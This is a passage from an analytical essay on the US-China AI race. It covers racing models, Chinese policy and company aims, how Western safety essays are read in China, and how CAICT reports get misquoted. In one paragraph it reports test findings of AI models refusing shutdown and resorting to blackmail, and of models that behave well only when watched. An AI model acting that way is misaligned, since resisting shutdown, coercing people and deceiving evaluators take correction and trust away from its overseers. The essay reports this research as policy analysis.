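In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. The follower gains from this when *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

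In this version of the model, a bigger lead makes the race safer, as Anthropic says. The passage Ding quotes is instead about what happens when more teams join. Extra teams make the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher levels.

Ding could have found better support in later work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, report a result by Stafford and colleagues that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Anthropic's programme could increase both the gap and the enmity, since tighter chip controls are meant to hold China back and Chinese readers see them as hostile. Relatedly, Ding warns that the controls will undermine cooperation on safety. His diffusion argument also helps his case, because if AI spreads slowly, coming second does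 less harm to the loser, and in the model, reducing that harm has the same effect as reducing enmity.

The model counts against the hope that mutual knowledge will make both sides more careful. In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because two teams that discover they are level will both cut safety to get ahead. This result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome and found that, in their version, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless very small leads decide the race.

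Knowing more about a rival can also reduce the pressure to hurry, if it shows that the rival is far behind. Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Ding's warnings that the West overrates Chinese capability would be similarly reassuring if they were still accurate, but Anthropic puts the gap at months. If the gap is that small, exact knowledge of each other's models could increase the pressure.

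The critics mostly want Westerners to learn about Chinese worries, rules and safety research rather than Chinese capability. In the model, this knowledge helps if it lowers enmity. Learning that a rival is careful is less reassuring by itself, because precautions slow development and make a leader easier to overtake.

### Is China racing too?

Chinese policy documents only modestly support the idea of a state-led race to AGI. According to Transformer, the main national plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing on other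 measures of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because of the limits they face. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI thinks this suits China's industrial strengths. Her view is compatible with Ding's, because a government can aim at diffusion and be bad at it.

Chinese companies have moved closer to the American pattern. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder told investors he was committed to building AGI. Chow described Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race had only one side is harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

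On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He reasons that if he stopped, other companies' models would still improve and end his career anyway. He concludes that he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

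In that passage Liu is talking about companies. Elsewhere he writes that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but it rests on the same idea as Anthropic's argument about the Communist Party, that the wrong people must not get the technology first. Liu's remedy is different, because he wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not ask for a Chinese lead. He speaks for himself, though Chinese media, including a state-owned outlet, covered the post sympathetically.

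Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked him (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). The ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

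Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security had named six main risks of AI, including threats to the political regime. He proposed stronger Party leadership and monitoring, but no slowdown. Official confidence in this approach may be partly sincere. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible.

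People who expect China to refuse restraint can point to this episode. But Amodei was unlikely to persuade Beijing. Four months earlier, his company had asked Washington to lock in a lead of up to two years, and in the essay that proposed the slowdown, he described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A country that is behind has good reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the country ahead. Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. So nobody has tested Graylin's claim that China would ease off if the United States did.

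When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to communicate about incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, and after the summit Trump said he still meant to outpace China. After another meeting in November, he announced that the two leaders would work on "joint guardrails", but China's published record of that meeting contains little detail. Rivals often make such arrangements while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they opened a hotline in 1963. An incident channel is still worth having even if the race is real, because it could stop an accident from turning into a crisis.

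### How well informed the race talk is

Thompson often hears people around the AI industry say "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend American strategy by arguing that China will not slow down. This is the ignorance the critics describe, though the evidence here is one journalist's recollection of conversations.

Some people who know more about China also believe it is competing with the United States over AI. Anthropic cites Chinese executives, a state-owned media outlet and Chinese military purchases. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology adviser, told the Senate in December 2025 that the Party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up with and pass the United States (Chhabra 2025). He based this on Xi's remarks to the Politburo that April. Tse, however, cites the same Politburo session as a sign of China's caution.

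Matt Sheehan, who also reads the Chinese sources, told Thompson that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. But he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that it would, because if China built it first, it could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan says that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. Their objection concerns what AI could do to weapons, so reading Chinese sources would not help resolve it.

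## Who reads whom, and what researchers are advised to do

Critics attribute Western errors to how little Chinese writing reaches Western readers. The explanation goes back to 2019, when Jeffrey Ding had spent a year translating Chinese articles on AI into English. He found that whatever made news in the West, such as a breakthrough at OpenAI or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, appeared in Chinese within a day or two, with analysis. Chinese technology outlets were competing hard, and some published more than their Western counterparts. Ding called this a language asymmetry because little Chinese writing reached the West in return.

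Ding's examples show what English readers were missing. Western journalists wrote headlines about Chinese tech giants outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Meanwhile Li Guofei, a respected figure in Chinese investment, had interviewed Tencent insiders and written that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as their own property. He also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. Readers of Li's essay would have thought less of Tencent's AI. Ding blamed the exaggeration partly on language, but also on sensational media and on interest groups that deliberately overestimated China, and translation would not fix those two problems.

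### Western essays in Chinese

Seven years later Calvin Duff, on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the Chinese half of the asymmetry in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four essays that predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building such systems. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a hypothetical race between the United States and China. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks and possible defences.

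"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay drew more than 20 articles each, "Situational Awareness" 13 and "Superintelligence Strategy" 6. Most articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff thinks the two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers, though anyone who opened several articles was counted more than once. The best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. Ding was already translating from both outlets in 2019, and referred to them by their Chinese names. AI Era still publishes quickly, and summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out.

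Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic. His figures support "serious" better than "sympathetic", because 85% of the pieces took no position on the essay they described. An outlet can summarise a prediction of catastrophe without endorsing it, and such predictions attract readers anywhere. A second wave of Chinese articles on "Situational Awareness" appeared about a year after its publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported good returns, which suggests that some readers were looking for investment advice.

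Chinese readers see far more Western writing than Western readers see of theirs, but the Chinese versions leave things out. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Among pieces on Amodei's essay, the share was 18%, or about four articles. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of his essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks that writers and editors made these cuts without state instruction, partly because their readers prefer technology to geopolitics. Someone who knows Amodei only from these versions would see him as a worried scientist and may not know that he wants to keep American chips from China.

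Four famous essays are little evidence of how ordinary safety research spreads, and view counts don't indicate whether officials or developers read them. State-affiliated bodies gave the essays little attention. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Duff draws on Matt Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation to argue that academics and journalists bring foreign debates into policymaking, so the coverage may have influence. He has not traced any particular rule to the coverage.

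Reports from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, are better evidence about people close to government. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on AI safety governance, cites an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. It recommends techniques from three Western organizations, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, for catching models that behave well only when watched. Ding translated a slide version of the report by four authors, including people affiliated with the industry and public security ministries, and said he had learned a lot from it. He concluded in ChinAI that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" global AI governance.

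### Chinese work in English

Readers of English have much more to choose from than they did in 2019. Besides Ding's newsletter, they can read Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* and the fortnightly China AI Bulletin. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, publishes the Bulletin, drawing on government filings, standards and lab releases. The Carnegie Endowment has traced how China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes grew out of the worries of a few scientists in the late 2010s. Some Chinese institutions also write in English. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), written for a Fudan University centre, discussed the second edition of that report in the month it came out.

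Chinese technical work is often written in English from the start. Shanghai AI Lab published its assessment of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in English, so language doesn't explain why an American safety researcher might not have heard of it. This weakens the critics' language-barrier explanation for technical papers, though it may still hold for policy documents, many of which exist only in Chinese. Even that barrier is lower now that a language model can translate a long report in minutes, though it is harder to know which reports matter.

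Chinese and Western experts also write some documents together. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 governments and three international bodies. The Chinese summary of its first edition, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's member. Bengio and Andrew Yao also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have been held five times since 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). At the latest meeting, in London in April 2026, the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

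These contacts have had some effect in China. CAICT's January report describes the statements from two earlier dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment judges that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern at home, though one that ranked behind economic growth, when they joined the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed a global statement on extinction risk.

Nobody appears to have measured how many Western safety researchers read Chinese work, or how often they cite it. ChinAI's subscriber count does not separate researchers from investors and students. Concordia has briefed more than a dozen organisations on its first report, including Google DeepMind and Brookings, but that does not show that anyone used it. Someone could apply Duff's method in reverse by choosing four Chinese safety reports, counting the English articles about them and recording what the articles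 leave out. Without such a study, the claim that Western researchers read little Chinese work rests on the experience of people like Ding. The China AI Bulletin says that discussions often take place among people with an "incomplete or outdated picture" of China. That is plausible, but people who write a newsletter about China have an interest in believing it.

Concordia's meetings in the United States in autumn 2026 give a small glimpse of what Western researchers know about China. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) recounts a Politico story about them. In October, a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind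 has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

It is encouraging that the researchers asked both questions, since a year earlier a podcast host had found people in Berkeley taking the answers for granted. But Concordia had been publishing on the second question for three years. Either the researchers had not seen its reports, or they had read them and wanted to question the people who wrote them. More reading would have helped them less on a mutual slowdown, because no published document settles what Beijing would do.

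### The advice, and a warning

Much of the advice to Western researchers comes from organisations that provide the services they recommend. The Safe AI Forum, which publishes the Bulletin, also co-organises the scientists' dialogues, and Concordia briefs foreigners and brings experts together. Still, the advice is mostly sound. The first step it recommends is to use Chinese primary sources and find out who issued each one.

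One issue of AI Safety in China from late 2025 shows why it matters who published a document. It covers a government white paper on arms control, which warned that AI could increase the dangers of dual-use chemicals but did not mention AI in its sections on biological, nuclear or cyber issues. It also covers a report that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator runs. That report described a threat to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. The same issue covers an argument by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that the central government should have the power to suspend AI development in extreme cases.

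Attributing all of this to "China" would be careless, because the sources differ in authority. The white paper has the most authority but contains the least about AI. The conference report came from experts, and official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Zhou spoke for himself and conceded that Chinese legal scholars disagree about the need for a comprehensive AI law. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* helps distinguish such sources, since it maps the governance bodies on both sides and profiles the most important Chinese officials.

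Researchers who cannot read Chinese are advised to work with someone who can. A group of volunteers with backgrounds in China studies compiled a long reading list on Chinese AI for newcomers. They warn that machine translation is imperfect and that readers who don't know the language should be slow to form strong views. They add that the subject is hard even for people who have lived in China.

In the summer of 2025, Ding reviewed CAICT's safety benchmark and concluded that its scope had narrowed, mostly to hallucinations. He repeated the point in early 2026, but a few weeks later he wrote in ChinAI that he had been wrong. He had missed CAICT's detailed tests of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, in which CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. Concordia's newsletter had described those tests in English before he repeated the mistake. Ding missed them despite his fluent Chinese,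 and checking this more optimistic newsletter might have prevented the mistake. Researchers on either side would do well to search for documents that contradict their own view.

Duff says dialogues can skip explaining the basic dangers and move to practical mechanisms, because Chinese technology circles already know the Western arguments. This is reasonable for scientists who follow the debate, but it would be a mistake with officials who know the debate only from versions that left out the parts about China.

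A harsher warning came in 2023 from a writer in China, on a forum popular with Western safety researchers. Some Westerners had taken a Chinese AI guideline as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. The writer called the guideline a "PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing, and thought the Westerners' hopes came from ignorance of how Beijing works. Even if the guideline became law, the writer argued, it would not be a step towards a treaty, just as rules for nuclear power stations are not a step towards nuclear disarmament. The writer also said that a line about safety in a Chinese scientist's paper proves little, because Chinese scientists know which phrases help to get a paper published in the West.

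Commenters objected that the post offered almost no evidence, such as examples from Chinese newspapers. One argued that a treaty does not require shared motives, because Beijing might accept limits on AI simply to protect its own stability.

The writer was too dismissive of Chinese rules. The mandatory checks before launch can keep a product off the market, so they are more than a PR statement. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 companies that had signed its voluntary safety commitments, and 18 companies had published accounts of what they were doing, though these are self-reported. The warning about treaties has held up much better. Domestic rules do not commit China to holding back if others do, and Beijing rejected the American slowdown proposal in September 2026. The rules are also thin for the most advanced AI. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose interview Ding recommended, says that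 they do not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### How to misquote CAICT

An earlier CAICT report, from 24 November 2025, shows how easily either camp can mislead with an official text. According to *AI Safety in China*, the report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It puts grave dangers from current systems first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but likely. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence get "medium-low priority", because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. CAICT adds that these risks call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

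CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, recognises loss of control as a very severe risk and wants to prepare for it, but ranks it below chatbots that leak information. An optimist could accurately report the severity and the call for preparation while leaving out the ranking. A pessimist could write that China considers loss of control a low priority, which attributes one think tank's view to the whole country, drops the word "medium", and omits both the reason for the ranking and the call for preparation.

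CAICT's ranking is open to dispute. Immature technology is usually unlikely to do harm soon, so CAICT comes close to counting one fact twice. A Western researcher who multiplied severity by likelihood might accept CAICT's judgement of both and still put the same risk first. They would then disagree much more about how to set priorities than about the danger.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The general Chinese word can mean that people lose command of a machine, or merely that the machine fails to work as intended, as in an ordinary malfunction. CAICT was discussing artificial general intelligence, so it probably meant more than a malfunction, but a careful reader would check the Chinese sentence before quoting the English one.

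The ranking also does not show that CAICT neglects dangerous AI in general. In its tests of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. But the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

CAICT is a think tank that advises the industry ministry and helps write standards. A fair summary of its position would be that in November 2025 it judged loss of control over artificial general intelligence to be very severe but unlikely soon, gave it medium-to-low priority, and recommended monitoring and preparation. The date belongs in the summary because three months later CAICT added loss of control to the risks its safety benchmark should cover.
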